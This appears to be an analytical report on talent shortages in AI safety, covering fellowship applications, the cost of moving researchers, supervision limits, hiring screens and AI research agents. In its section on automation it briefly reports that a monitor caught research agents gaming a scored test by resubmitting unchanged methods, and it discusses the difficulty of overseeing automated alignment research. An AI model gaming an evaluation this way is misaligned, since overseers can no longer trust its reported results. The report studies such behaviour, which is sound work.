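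Part of that increase has little to do with interest in safety. By the end of 2023 OpenAI was one of the best-known companies in the world. It also made applying easy by requiring no previous experience in alignment and promising an answer within four weeks of the deadline. Even so, 2,700 applications strongly suggest that more than a few people are interested in doing this research for pay.

Governments now run open calls too. The UK AI Security Institute opened its Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million, offering grants of up to £1 million. By February 2026, other backers had joined, the fund had reached £27 million, and the institute had chosen its first 60 projects. A grant near £1 million can pay for a small research group for a year or more, so an established academic could build a team around the new topic without leaving her university.

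Fellowships draw even more applicants for their size. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts the acceptance rate for many of them below 3%, which would make them harder to get into than an Ivy League university. The overview also found 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for policy and governance work on extreme AI risks. Most had plenty of applicants, and its best guess for their combined output is in the mid-hundreds of fellows a year.

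If every programme accepted 3% of applicants, the 2,000 to 2,500 fellows expected in 2026 would imply between 67,000 and 83,000 applications. The real total must be lower, since some fellowships are far less selective. The number of people applying is lower still. MATS and Astra, a fellowship run by Constellation, look much alike but may select for different things, so a sensible candidate applies to both and probably to several others. If each applicant made five applications, even the higher total would come from fewer than 17,000 people. That is still many times the number of places, but the number of rejections overstates the number of willing workers, since a person who applies to five programmes and enters none is counted five times.

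Application counts also include people who could not do the work. A programme with a famous name, a stipend and a short form will attract some applicants who know little about it. The acceptance rate doesn't show how many of the rejected applicants were good candidates.

Some of the work that established academics propose is not new. A professor of formal verification can describe her next project as AI safety, and by AI Impacts' definition she would be correct. If she would have done the same project with another funder's money, the grant may not have added any research to the field. A funder could check for this by comparing each proposal with the applicant's earlier papers. Relabelling can still be useful, because a professor who starts going to safety workshops may later move into safety research. But a call for proposals that mostly attracts work from neighbouring fields will make researchers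 seem much easier to recruit into AI safety than they are.

### The price of a change of direction

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) measured how much money it takes to change what scientists work on. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives many of its grants for topics that scientists choose, but it also issues calls for research on topics it chooses, such as a particular disease or method. The further a call is from a scientist's past work, the more material, and perhaps new techniques, she has to learn before she can compete.

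Myers used this difference to estimate how much more grant money it takes to attract scientists whose earlier work is less related to a call for applications. According to the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH), the study took NIH grant data from 2002 to 2009 and scored how similar each applicant's earlier work was to the aims of each call. If scientists could change topics freely, this similarity wouldn't affect who applied. If changing topics is hard, fewer scientists apply when their earlier work is less similar, and attracting them takes more money. A larger prize also draws more competitors, which lowers each applicant's chance of winning, so Myers estimated a model in which scientists take their rivals' likely entry into account.

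Getting scientists to change research direction is expensive, according to one study. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the abstract of an early version, which says that a change of one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The abstract calls a change of that size "qualitatively small". These figures imply initial funding of about $330,000 a year. The published version's abstract gives no dollar amount, but it still says that a small change takes substantial funding and that switching costs are large.

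How much money a larger move requires depends on how scientists value money. Suppose that a scientist's net gain from a grant is *k* ln *M* − *cd*, where *M* is the size of the grant and *d* is the distance she has to move, so that each extra dollar is worth less to her than the last. (This is a simplification for illustration, not Myers's model.) If moving one standard deviation requires four times the money, moving two requires sixteen times, or about $5 million a year more than the starting point. If she instead values each extra dollar equally, moving two requires only $2 million a year more. Both assumptions fit the estimate for one standard deviation, but their results for two differ by a factor of two and a half. Leaving one field for another could mean moving more than two standard deviations.

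Even so, the largest funders could afford this. Paying an extra $1 million a year to each of 100 established scientists would cost $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to give for AI safety in 2026. Whether that would be good value depends on which scientists moved. In the early abstract, Myers judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be quite similar at current levels of funding. In the published version, Myers estimated that the scientists who pursue targeted grants are more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

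The price of getting biomedical scientists to change topics could be too high or too low an estimate for AI safety. Much technical safety work uses the same methods as other machine learning, so some researchers would not have to change their work much. Some also think the subject is important and might accept less money than a scientist who sees only a change of topic. But an AI company may be offering the same person far more than an NIH grant. The scientists in Myers's data could also take a targeted grant while keeping their laboratories and other projects, whereas some employers in long-term risk research would ask them to give these up.

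### Why a good career discourages the move

Scientists also care about priority and prestige. LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019) notes that this can lead them to prefer different research from what society would like. In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, the philosopher Adrian Currie applied this worry to existential risk. He distinguished "cold" searches, in which researchers work methodically through ideas close to those they already expect to succeed, from "hot" searches, in which they jump to distant ones. He argued that modern science rewards cold searches but that the study of existential risk needs hot ones, because the events are unprecedented and complex, and no single discipline covers them.

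Much of his account of the rewards comes from the philosopher of science Kyle Stanford. Scientists today depend on their peers for jobs and recognition, so they benefit from asking questions their peers already find interesting. Since the Second World War they have also depended on peer-reviewed grants, which usually require them to state their goals and likely results in advance. Large laboratories add to the caution, because a laboratory head who takes up an unorthodox programme risks her reputation and the jobs of her junior scientists.

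Currie also pointed to the shortage of permanent posts. He cited a 2017 editorial in *Nature* on a survey of more than 5,000 early-career scientists, three-quarters of whom intended to stay in research. In the United Kingdom, only three or four in every hundred PhD students get a permanent university post. People facing those odds have good reason to choose topics that hiring committees recognise. Interdisciplinary work is a poor choice for getting hired, because the best-regarded journals tend to publish research at the core of a single discipline.

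Currie uses the philosopher Huw Price's term "reputation trap" for subjects that can damage a respectable scientist's name even if she only considers them with an open mind. Existential risk is an obvious candidate because it resembles film plots. Scientists who work on a technology are best placed to notice its dangers, but raising them may harm their colleagues and themselves, because new researchers and funding can quickly leave a line of research that begins to seem illegitimate.

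This explains how a scientist could approve of the research and still avoid it, but Currie did not measure how many do. He called his argument very general and allowed for glaring local exceptions. AI safety may now be one. A researcher can work on interpretability or robustness, publish at the same conferences as before and count it as safety research. Companies, a British government institute and several large donors pay for this work. The subject is also no longer eccentric, since half of a sample of AI researchers put at least a 10% chance on extinction or something comparable.

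Some of the stigma may remain. In the 2023 survey, 55% of those who answered thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI were almost entirely or to a large extent due to misunderstandings of AI research. Many of them probably had the general public in mind, but a professor who leaves computer vision to study the loss of human control can still expect some colleagues to think she has misunderstood something. She would face less of this if she moved to a broadly defined safety topic, which may help explain why researchers approve of safety research more readily than they name existential risk as their concern.

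### Keen juniors, scarce seniors

Todd's statement no longer holds for people at the start of a career. Far more of them apply for fellowships than the programmes can take, though the work once had little standing. Fellowships now carry some prestige because they are selective. Graduate students also have less of a reputation in another field and no laboratory to support, so they give up less by changing direction. OpenAI's awards show that funders have responded. By Leike's count, 25 of the 50 went to graduate students, but OpenAI had set up a special fellowship for them, so the split reflects the design of the programme as well as the applicants.

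Currie's argument gives junior researchers reasons for caution too. A professor with a permanent post can publish a few unfashionable papers at less risk than a student who still needs a job. The professor hesitates mostly because she would give up her grants, her students' prospects and the recognition that comes more easily to people who are already well known. She would give up much less by adding a safety project to her existing work. University groups received 22 of OpenAI's awards, so some established academics want the money on those terms. Fewer may want to leave their posts for a small nonprofit.

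Employers see something similar in operations work. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, they usually want someone who is both experienced and committed to the mission, but mostly find "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors". The overview describes this as anecdotal. It also says that moving from business into AI safety as a senior manager can take an enormous effort, so some people who seem uninterested may just have no practical way in.

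Senior researchers would be scarce even if interest were the same at every age. Even McAleese's higher estimate for 2016 is so low that hardly anyone can have ten years' experience of technical AI safety research. The field can get more senior researchers only by waiting for junior ones to gain experience or by persuading experienced people to come from elsewhere. The interest of experienced people matters only in the second case.

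It is unclear how many senior researchers would move to safety research, because funders have mostly tested their interest with funding calls that let them stay where they are. A better test would be to offer a group of respected machine-learning researchers several years of secure funding, at different salaries, to work on safety full time, and to record who accepts and why others refuse. If most refused even generous terms, Todd's explanation would still hold for the people the field most lacks.

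## Which skills are scarce, and why supervision limits growth

In 2018 Berthet, a co-founder of EA France, and Bramford, a freelance marketing consultant, studied what was holding back work on existential risk. They reviewed the literature and interviewed more than 20 people, including staff at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, leaders of independent projects, and people hoping to enter the field. They concluded that the central bottleneck was a lack of senior people to mentor and coordinate the many newcomers who wanted to help. They suspected that this would remain the central bottleneck "for no more than 3 years, and possibly a lot less".

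Their optimism depended on recruiting from outside. They thought organisations could find people who already had the skills and motivation if professionals took charge of branding, recruitment and partnerships. They had just helped set up a consultancy for this kind of work, so they had an interest in believing it would succeed. They also saw that it might fail, because the field needed prestige to attract the senior researchers whose excellent work would earn that prestige.

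### What employers have said since 2024

The fellowship programme MATS has interviewed employers twice about whom they need. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams (a pseudonym), Jones and colleagues held 31 interviews with senior researchers, leaders of organisations, funders and others. The interviews only partly supported a claim the team had often heard, that a lack of research leadership was the main limit on AI safety. The claim applied mostly to mid-sized organisations, and even there people skills often mattered more than deep insight. Most small organisations had formed around a founder's vision and already had plenty of ideas.

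The second study found a clearer shortage. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and reported that technical organisations had too few senior people who could supervise others. Even organisations with money could not take on many juniors, because each senior can mentor only a few before the quality drops. They therefore hired people who could work with little supervision, which made it harder for anyone else to get started. A few large organisations could have trained more people, but internal limits on headcount stopped them from hiring.

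The shortage may have worsened between the two studies as more juniors arrived, or the second set of interviewees may just have felt it more. We can't tell which, because both studies report a general impression instead of counting answers. John Teichman alone conducted, analysed and wrote up all the interviews for the second study. MATS chose the organisations in that study from its own knowledge of the field, and spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical work. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, nobody had formally checked, though Teichman's impression was that they were "directionally correct".

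MATS also has a stake in the results, because it trains researchers for these employers and both write-ups end with a request for donations. This is a good reason to discount the second study's conclusion that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring. The shortage of senior staff is more believable, because MATS mostly trains junior researchers and would gain more from reporting a shortage of them.

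Job adverts provide evidence independent of MATS's interviews. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026, excluding the leading AI companies. Of these, 46% had an explicitly senior title and only 6%, or about four posts, were open to people early in their careers. A single-day count exaggerates the share of posts that are slow to fill, as senior posts probably are, and it misses people hired without an advert. But if these organisations had plenty of spare capacity to supervise, they would presumably advertise more than a handful of junior posts.

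### What a senior researcher provides

A senior researcher's first job is to give direction, because without it a junior researcher can spend six months answering a question that turns out not to matter. One reader of Berthet and Bramford who had screened candidates for AI research thought this risk was greater in AI safety than elsewhere in AI. Safety researchers often have to turn a vague intuition into a precise problem before they can start, whereas in other areas someone has usually done this already.

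The same reader said that safety researchers need to be their own harshest critics, and that machine learning tends to encourage sloppiness. Until a junior researcher learns to doubt her own results, her supervisor has to do it for her. For example, if a bug makes a safety method look effective, she may not look for the mistake because she is pleased with the result.

Senior researchers also help employers assess candidates. Employers told MATS Research that academic references were of little use because "every professor says their students are brilliant". They gave much more weight to the opinion of a known AI safety researcher who had worked with the candidate. A senior researcher can give that opinion only about people she has watched closely, so the number of newcomers she can vouch for is also small.

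Suppose each junior researcher needs five hours of a senior's time a week: one for a meeting, three for reading code and drafts, and one for unexpected problems. Four juniors then take up half of a 40-hour week, and eight take up all of it. Seniors also have their own research to do, and Berthet and Bramford listed other demands on them, including recruitment, grant proposals, meetings with policymakers and keeping up with one another's work.

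Some of this work doesn't require a senior researcher. Another reader of the 2018 report, who had worked with leaders in the field, said that excellent executive assistants had been hugely helpful to them. Research managers can also take over some supervision, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that they are particularly hard to find.

### How quickly the number of seniors can grow

Suppose each senior researcher trains *k* juniors at a time, training takes *T* years on average, and a share *p* of the juniors become senior. Each senior then produces *kp*/*T* new seniors a year. If a share *d* of seniors leave each year, the number of seniors grows at a yearly rate of *kp*/*T* − *d*.

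If *k* = 4, *T* = 4, *p* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.1, each senior produces 0.2 new seniors a year, one in ten seniors leaves each year, and the number of seniors grows by 10% a year. These values are illustrative, because nobody has published good measurements.

| Change to the example | Yearly growth | Years for the number of seniors to double |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 7.3 |
| Share who become senior doubles to 0.4 | 30% | 2.6 |
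| Each senior trains six juniors | 20% | 3.8 |
| Training takes three years | 17% | 4.5 |
| Share of seniors who leave halves to 0.05 | 15% | 5.0 |
| Each senior trains eight juniors, but only 0.1 become senior | 10% | 7.3 |
| Share who become senior halves to 0.1 | 0% | never |

Doubling *p* triples the growth rate because the same number of seniors leave either way. The number of people who want training doesn't appear in the formula, because once every place is full, extra applicants only give mentors more people to choose from.

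The formula slightly overstates growth because it assumes that juniors finish at a steady rate, when many juniors in a growing field have only just started. If every junior needs exactly four years and seniors fill each vacancy immediately, the long-run growth rate is about 7.5% instead of the formula's 10%, and doubling *p* raises it to about 19% instead of 30%.

The shortage of seniors may have outlasted the 2018 forecast because the field recruited beginners faster than it could train them, which worsens a shortage even while the number of seniors rises. McAleese's estimates imply that the AI safety workforce grew by about 40% a year from 2022 to 2025. The growth rate for seniors is unknown, but if it had been 10% a year, their number would have risen by a third while the workforce nearly tripled, and each senior would have had about twice as many colleagues to guide.

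Training programmes can probably change *p* most easily by choosing better people for their existing places. Selection matters a great deal at MATS, where the main research phase lasted ten weeks in 2024. Because the necessary skills usually take years to develop, yams and colleagues wrote that picking applicants who were "90 percent of the way there" was more reliable than training even a very fast learner from scratch. However, employers told MATS Research that a three-month project was often too short to tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision.

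Raising *k* is riskier, since a mentor with twice as many juniors may train each of them less well. This is why the example with eight juniors shows no gain. Giving the mentor a research manager avoids some of the loss. Shortening *T* is harder for a fellowship, because it lasts only a few months, a small part of the training. Employers have more influence over *T*, through how difficult they make juniors' work and how quickly they correct it.

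Employers and funders can also lower *d* by offering secure funding and better pay. Whether someone counts as having left depends on what they do next. A senior who moves from a nonprofit to an AI company's safety team is still working in the field, but she may stop training anyone outside the company.

Recruiting experienced people from elsewhere avoids the training loop. If the field has 100 senior researchers and is growing at 10% a year, ten outsiders who can start supervising at once would raise the first year's increase from 10 to 20. Berthet and Bramford's plan to do this was sensible, but whether it can work depends on which skills outsiders already have.

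### Three kinds of researcher

In a 2024 study, yams and colleagues divided researchers into three types. Connectors join theory to experiments and open new lines of research. Iterators run experiments quickly, learn from the results and choose the next experiment well. Amplifiers can do useful research but are at their best managing people and projects or explaining the work to others. These categories are rough, and people tend to acquire the other types' skills with experience.

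Most organisations wanted Iterators. Safety teams at AI companies needed people to run their long lists of experiments, and small organisations needed people to pursue the founder's ideas. Organisations of 10 to 30 people wanted Amplifiers even more, because at about 20 staff the founders could no longer manage everyone themselves. Hardly anyone was looking for another Connector. One interviewee said there were already many "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good.

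The field may still have lacked good Connectors. A reader of the study pointed out that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A Connector with a promising new agenda might start her own organisation and employ Iterators, so no existing organisation would advertise a vacancy for her. Funders' answers were similarly biased towards existing work. They told MATS that independent researchers should propose more projects within a few established directions and fewer speculative new ones.

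Some interviewees asked for something like "50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them, and 1-2 connectors". That is five Iterators per Amplifier, but 25 to 50 per Connector, so one person's research direction can occupy a much larger team than one manager can supervise day to day. A contributor to the study estimated in its comments that a manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators and is responsible for about half of the team's output.

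A member of Anthropic's interpretability team made the same point from an employer's perspective. The team considered managers its most important hires and expected a shortage of them to limit its growth. It was struggling to find managers who had research or engineering experience, were good at managing people, and were enthusiastic about the team's agenda. The MATS contributor predicted that if the shortage became severe, Anthropic would make the role less demanding, as Google DeepMind had done by separating people managers from research leads.

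This split makes outside recruitment look more promising. According to the 2024 study, the general labour market has plenty of people with an Amplifier's skills. An Iterator from outside may need six months or more of training, and a Connector is almost impossible to find there, because people learn to reason about AI safety mainly by doing a lot of it. About 18 months after the study, Ryan Kidd of MATS said on the podcast Into AI Safety that Amplifiers were the low-hanging fruit of field-building. By hiring them, organisations could free their best researchers from much of the management without having to find more people like those researchers.

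### Research taste

Research taste, the ability to choose and plan worthwhile projects, is harder to bring in from outside. MATS Research called it perhaps the most essential and elusive skill to develop. It includes knowing when to drop a project because early results show it won't work. A researcher who lacks taste may write excellent code and still need a senior colleague to make these decisions.

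Iterators seem to acquire taste by running many experiments and discussing them with other researchers. Connectors depend more on long arguments with people who know the literature, who are usually busy senior researchers. Recognising taste also takes time. Most of the 2024 interviewees who discussed this thought the way to identify a strong Connector was long conversations with several experts, usually over some weeks. A few thought a test of general intelligence or programming would be enough.

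Readers of Berthet and Bramford had already disagreed about this in 2018. One cited Paul Christiano, a leading AI alignment researcher. About 100 people a year were completing doctorates in machine learning, but the reader didn't know which qualities set Christiano apart from them and had almost no idea how to recruit more people like him. The reader who had screened candidates replied that the important skills were fairly easy to judge from someone's past work and a conversation. A third thought the two were talking about different people, and that ordinary hiring methods might find good researchers but miss the few who could found a new subfield.

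A supervisor needs enough research judgement to keep four junior researchers on worthwhile projects, but she doesn't need to be as exceptional a researcher as Paul Christiano. This matters for the growth model because programmes that treat every senior researcher as a rare genius will underestimate how many people they could train to supervise.

### Engineering, security and government experience

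AI companies also need people who can work in a very large codebase. According to yams and colleagues, many good developers would struggle if they started work in the code of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The member of Anthropic's interpretability team said one of the team's best-known papers would have been impossible without research engineers, and thought the study had undervalued them.

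Fellowships can teach only some of the scarce skills. MATS Research distinguished researchers who test new safety ideas from engineers who build them into a company's products. The engineers must make a model less harmful without making it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Nobody can practise this outside a leading company, and these companies mostly fill the roles from their own engineering staff. Fellows could at least learn to work in a large shared codebase, and employers suggested that programmes provide one.

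Information security skills are scarce because very few programmes teach them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an analysis in which nearly half of the AI company jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board required security skills. Other industries train security specialists in large numbers, and AI safety organisations could hire these specialists if they could match their current pay and interest them in the work.

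In policy, the scarce skill is knowing how governments work. Employers told MATS Research that many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist, which rules they can make or how Congress differs from the executive branch. Much of this is hard to learn from books, especially when a proposal has a chance and how to work with people who disagree. Employers recommended placing fellows in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks, which they thought far more valuable than a solo policy project.

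The supervisors for such placements don't have to come from the AI safety field. A former official who knows nothing about the alignment problem can still teach someone how a bill becomes law. The limit in the growth model might therefore constrain policy work less than technical research. But the evidence is thin. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found almost no recent public information on what governance organisations need, and its most comprehensive public source dated from 2023.

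### Generalists

Kairos and Constellation argued in spring 2026 that the most severe shortage was of generalists. Drawing on their own hiring and conversations with about 30 senior leaders, they reported that a research post often attracts dozens of qualified applicants. A non-research post might receive hundreds of applications, but often only zero to five applicants meet the core requirements of strong commitment to the mission, meaningful knowledge of AI safety and general competence. They made this claim while announcing the Generator Residency, a programme to train generalists, and did not name the employers concerned.

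Few newcomers aim for generalist jobs. Kairos and Constellation estimated that existing programmes led to only five to ten hires of generalists for field-building each year. The shortage seems worst in senior roles, where *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found heads of operations and chiefs of staff especially scarce. Not having a head of operations can also delay research hiring, because somebody has to run the hiring rounds and set up systems for a larger team. If a researcher takes over this work out of duty, the organisation loses some of their research.

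Critics say that employers have created much of this shortage by defining fit too narrowly. One wrote that organisations expected so much evidence of commitment that they ruled out 99% of applicants, even though a web designer or personnel manager was unlikely to do much harm by moving on to work that speeds up AI. Someone replied that the requirement was more about knowing the field, its terms and how to talk to people in it, all of which affect how well someone does the job.

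The same dispute arose when *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* claimed that almost no pools of experienced field-builders existed outside AI safety. A reader called this astounding. The environmental movement has been building its field for more than a century, and labour, health and religious movements employ many organisers. The author replied that such people exist but are hard to reach, since they share no professional community and rarely have "field-building" in their job titles. That reply supports better searching much more than it supports treating these people as unavailable.

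Much depends on how long an outsider needs to learn about AI safety. Some people who run operations at AI safety organisations think a capable senior professional can learn enough in weeks, while her judgement took years to acquire. A former organiser of an AI safety group doubted this was possible without a lot of individual mentoring. Both views could be right for different jobs. Someone who runs payroll hardly needs to understand alignment, but people who choose which researchers to train or fund will make serious mistakes if they don't understand it.

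The figure of zero to five therefore plausibly describes how employers sort applications, but it doesn't measure how many applicants could have done the work. Two of the three requirements concern commitment and prior knowledge, which outside applicants usually lack at the start. An employer could find out how much these two requirements matter by hiring a few experienced outsiders, giving them a month's instruction and comparing their work with that of insiders.

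### Whether AI systems relax the limit

The employers whom MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 expected automation to raise the standard for human researchers. They said senior engineers used AI tools far more effectively than juniors because they noticed when the generated code was poorly designed, whereas juniors often accepted code that someone then had to rewrite. Employers expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, and most technical organisations thought Connectors would become more valuable within two years. Automation could still ease the limit on supervision if AI systems did the work of junior researchers, leaving fewer people to supervise, or did some of the supervision, so that each senior could train more people.

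Experiments from 2026 give a more mixed picture. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training). For each behaviour, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a small model for up to 48 hours. The agents could build on one another's results.

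A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect one. For example, a method that raised a model from 60% to 80% on a test would close half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from several tests with a geometric mean, so a method that brought no improvement on one test scored zero overall. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten behaviours, the agents' leading method also improved results on a further test the agents had never seen.

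For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid the human researchers $150 an hour. So five agents could work for 48 hours for $960, not counting the computers they trained the models on, while one person's eight hours cost $1,200.

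Chen and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was uneven. The humans submitted an idea once and couldn't improve it after seeing the results, whereas the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. Two of the three researchers were affiliated with Anthropic, which makes the model and has an interest in showing what it can do.

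In a second comparison, the one most relevant to supervision, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that the agents didn't need an experienced person to suggest a method. But the human guidance was a single idea at the start, and two and a half years' experience would not make most people senior. The experiment didn't test what happens when a supervisor reads the results each week and tells the agents what to change.

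The agents also had a clear target, because the researchers had chosen and checked the tests in advance. In working towards it, they behaved much like Iterators. For flattery, 98% of their methods were variations on one approach already prominent in the literature. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another AI model rated as novel, the agents produced more original ones, though these did not always work better on wider tests of behaviour.

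*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on research without a clear target. It used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that a table of data has changed in ways that make a model's predictions unreliable. The agent, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use to write its own paper on each question. Researchers from the original teams then graded the agent's papers.

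The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their papers were still clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and neither spent half of the money available.

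AI reviewers found many of the weaknesses that the human experts later raised, but listed them alongside minor complaints. The agents didn't work out which weaknesses were fatal, and they narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of starting again. These were failures of research taste. A senior researcher would have been useful at these points, but Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents no scientific guidance during the runs and so can't say how much it would have helped.

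Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew an AI had written them, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further tests with newer models, and the results could change quickly. In mid-2026, at least, agents could do a good deal of an Iterator's work if a person had already decided how to measure success, but much less otherwise.

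Checking the work could then become the new limit. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that important parts of alignment research are hard to supervise, so automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Researchers might then be confident that an unsafe system was safe. Some problems are easier to catch. Chen and colleagues' monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and most of those agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. An argument about how a future system will behave can't be checked against a score, so a person with good judgement still has to read it.

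Automation could also change how people become senior. It might shorten *T* in the growth model, since a junior with a team of agents can run more experiments in a month and see more of them fail. But Iterators develop taste by running experiments and working out why the results surprised them. If organisations give that work to agents and stop hiring juniors, fewer people will get this practice, and the field will have to find future supervisors elsewhere.

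## Why many applicants and unfilled posts exist together

A shortage of supervisors explains why organisations hire few people, but not why some of them search for months, hear from hundreds of applicants and then leave the post empty. Rejected applicants often conclude that skilled people are plentiful and that the field lacks only jobs, or the money to create them. Employers tend to think that hardly any applicants have what the work requires. Both could be right about their own experience if suitable applicants are a small minority and employers have no easy way to identify them.

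### A screen for a thousand applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply to an organisation and 50 of them would do well there. If the first screen passes 60% of those 50 and 4% of the other 950, 30 suitable people and 38 unsuitable ones get through. Suitable people then make up 44% of those who pass, and the screen has rejected 20 people who would have done well.

This is a fairly good screen, since only 5% of the original applicants were suitable. But two in five of the suitable people are still rejected, and if they talk to each other they will find that other able people were rejected too. The employer was right about 98% of the 932 people it rejected.

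Suppose a suitable hire adds one unit of value and an unsuitable one subtracts one, because colleagues have to check and redo the work. If the employer hired at random from the 68, the average hire would be worth (30 − 38)/68, or about −0.12, so it would be better to hire nobody, even though 30 of the candidates are suitable. The employer therefore adds a work test, which 70% of the suitable candidates and 20% of the others pass.

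| Point in the process | Suitable people left | Others left | Share suitable | Average value of a hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 50 | 950 | 5% | −0.90 |
| After the screen | 30 | 38 | 44% | −0.12 |
| After the work test | 21 | about 8 | 73% | +0.47 |

Even when hiring looks worthwhile, a shortage of supervision can change the decision. If supervising a new hire takes hours in which a senior researcher would have produced 0.5 units of her own work, the employer loses slightly by hiring and leaves the post empty. An employer whose senior researchers have more time to spare, so that the same hours are worth only 0.2 units, would fill the post from the same candidates. A long trial could show which of the remaining candidates are suitable, but it would use the same scarce hours.

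### Two views of the same hiring round

*After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019), written under a pseudonym, describes 20 applications for positions concerned with the long-term future, grantmaking or building the effective altruism movement. None led to an offer, although the applicant had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. The applications took seven to eight weeks of full-time work, and only four of the 20 hiring processes included any pay.

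The applicant seems to have reached the final stage for five of the positions. Those employers probably did not see the applicant as obviously unsuitable, though each decided against an offer after a close look. In another case, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security interviewed the applicant and then decided to hire nobody.

Someone else replied with time records from a 2018 job search. Open Philanthropy had rejected both people after the same work test, which involved taking notes on a conversation. The second person got a place on the Future of Humanity Institute's Research Scholars Programme after spending 30 hours on the application, while the first had spent 50 hours applying without success. Two cases can't show what happens to most applicants, and people with unusually bad luck have more reason to write about it.

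Open Philanthropy has described what was apparently the same hiring round from the employer's side. In February 2018 it advertised for generalist research analysts, whose work included evaluating its past grants. Muehlhauser (2019), in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*, reported that applicants went through a résumé screen, three remote work tests and usually an interview. Open Philanthropy then invited 17 people to a paid three-month trial, and 12 took part. It hired five people, four after the trial and one based on outstanding work tests.

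More than a hundred applicants to Open Philanthropy had very strong résumés and seemed to share its aims. Muehlhauser concluded that the talent pool was strong but that the organisation's ability to assess and use it was weak. In most cases, he and his colleagues couldn't tell who would be a good fit until about two months into the trial. Much of the work was also new to the organisation, so it had no finished examples to show people and few training materials. It would have needed both before it could take on most of the strongest applicants.

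This is good evidence that money was not the main limit, because Open Philanthropy could pay twelve people for three months and give severance pay to those it didn't hire. It is weaker evidence that a hundred people could have done the job. Open Philanthropy says in *Our approach to recruiting a strong team* that it has found impressive résumés surprisingly poor at predicting how people will work. Even after several rounds of testing, only a third of the trialists got jobs.

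Todd had reached a similar view about effective altruism as a whole by the time of a podcast from 80,000 Hours (2020). He said the movement had first needed money and then talented people, but now mainly needed specialist skills and organisations with the capacity and managers to train people. Applicants still had the same difficulty in later years. *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* describes about 25 applications, each for a role that drew hundreds of candidates, and in one case more than 1,200.

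In February 2026, job seekers were asking why organisations with money and an urgent problem did not hire as technology companies had during the pandemic, when many took on people who didn't quite fit and trained them. They argued that if the organisations had too few managers to do this, they should spend money to recruit more. This is a fair challenge to employers that blame their vacancies on a general lack of talent. But it doesn't show that the rejected applicants could have done the jobs, and managers are among the people the field finds hardest to hire.

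### How much an application reveals

An unsigned analysis of fellowship selection, apparently written inside MATS (2026), gives much more detailed figures. For the summer 2026 round, MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 2,203 applicants, of whom 804 reached mentor review. Mentors ranked 189 of those, and MATS made offers to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list. More places would probably have helped those 63, but mentors had reviewed another 615 applicants and ranked none of them.

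MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that the information in applications together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three earlier rounds, each with only 55 to 67 fellows. It concludes that reviewers can at best hope to spot the people unlikely to succeed, and that ranking applicants within the top fifth is largely guesswork.

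A timed coding test was especially misleading. In 70 to 78% of random pairings of an admitted and a rejected applicant, the admitted one had the higher coding score. Among admitted fellows, however, the score had almost no relationship with mentors' ratings. MATS's new central review, which used a language model to grade applicants' materials, did no better on a different measure. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports a correlation of only 0.05 between the review's scores for 87 applicants and their results on a work test designed by Anthropic.

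These figures make selection look worse than it is. Only people who got through the earlier stages have ratings or work-test results, so the comparisons leave out most of the weak applicants whom the process correctly removed. Similarly, height would seem to matter less than it does if a basketball team compared only its own players, because it had already turned away the short ones. Mentors' ratings are also a rough measure of performance.

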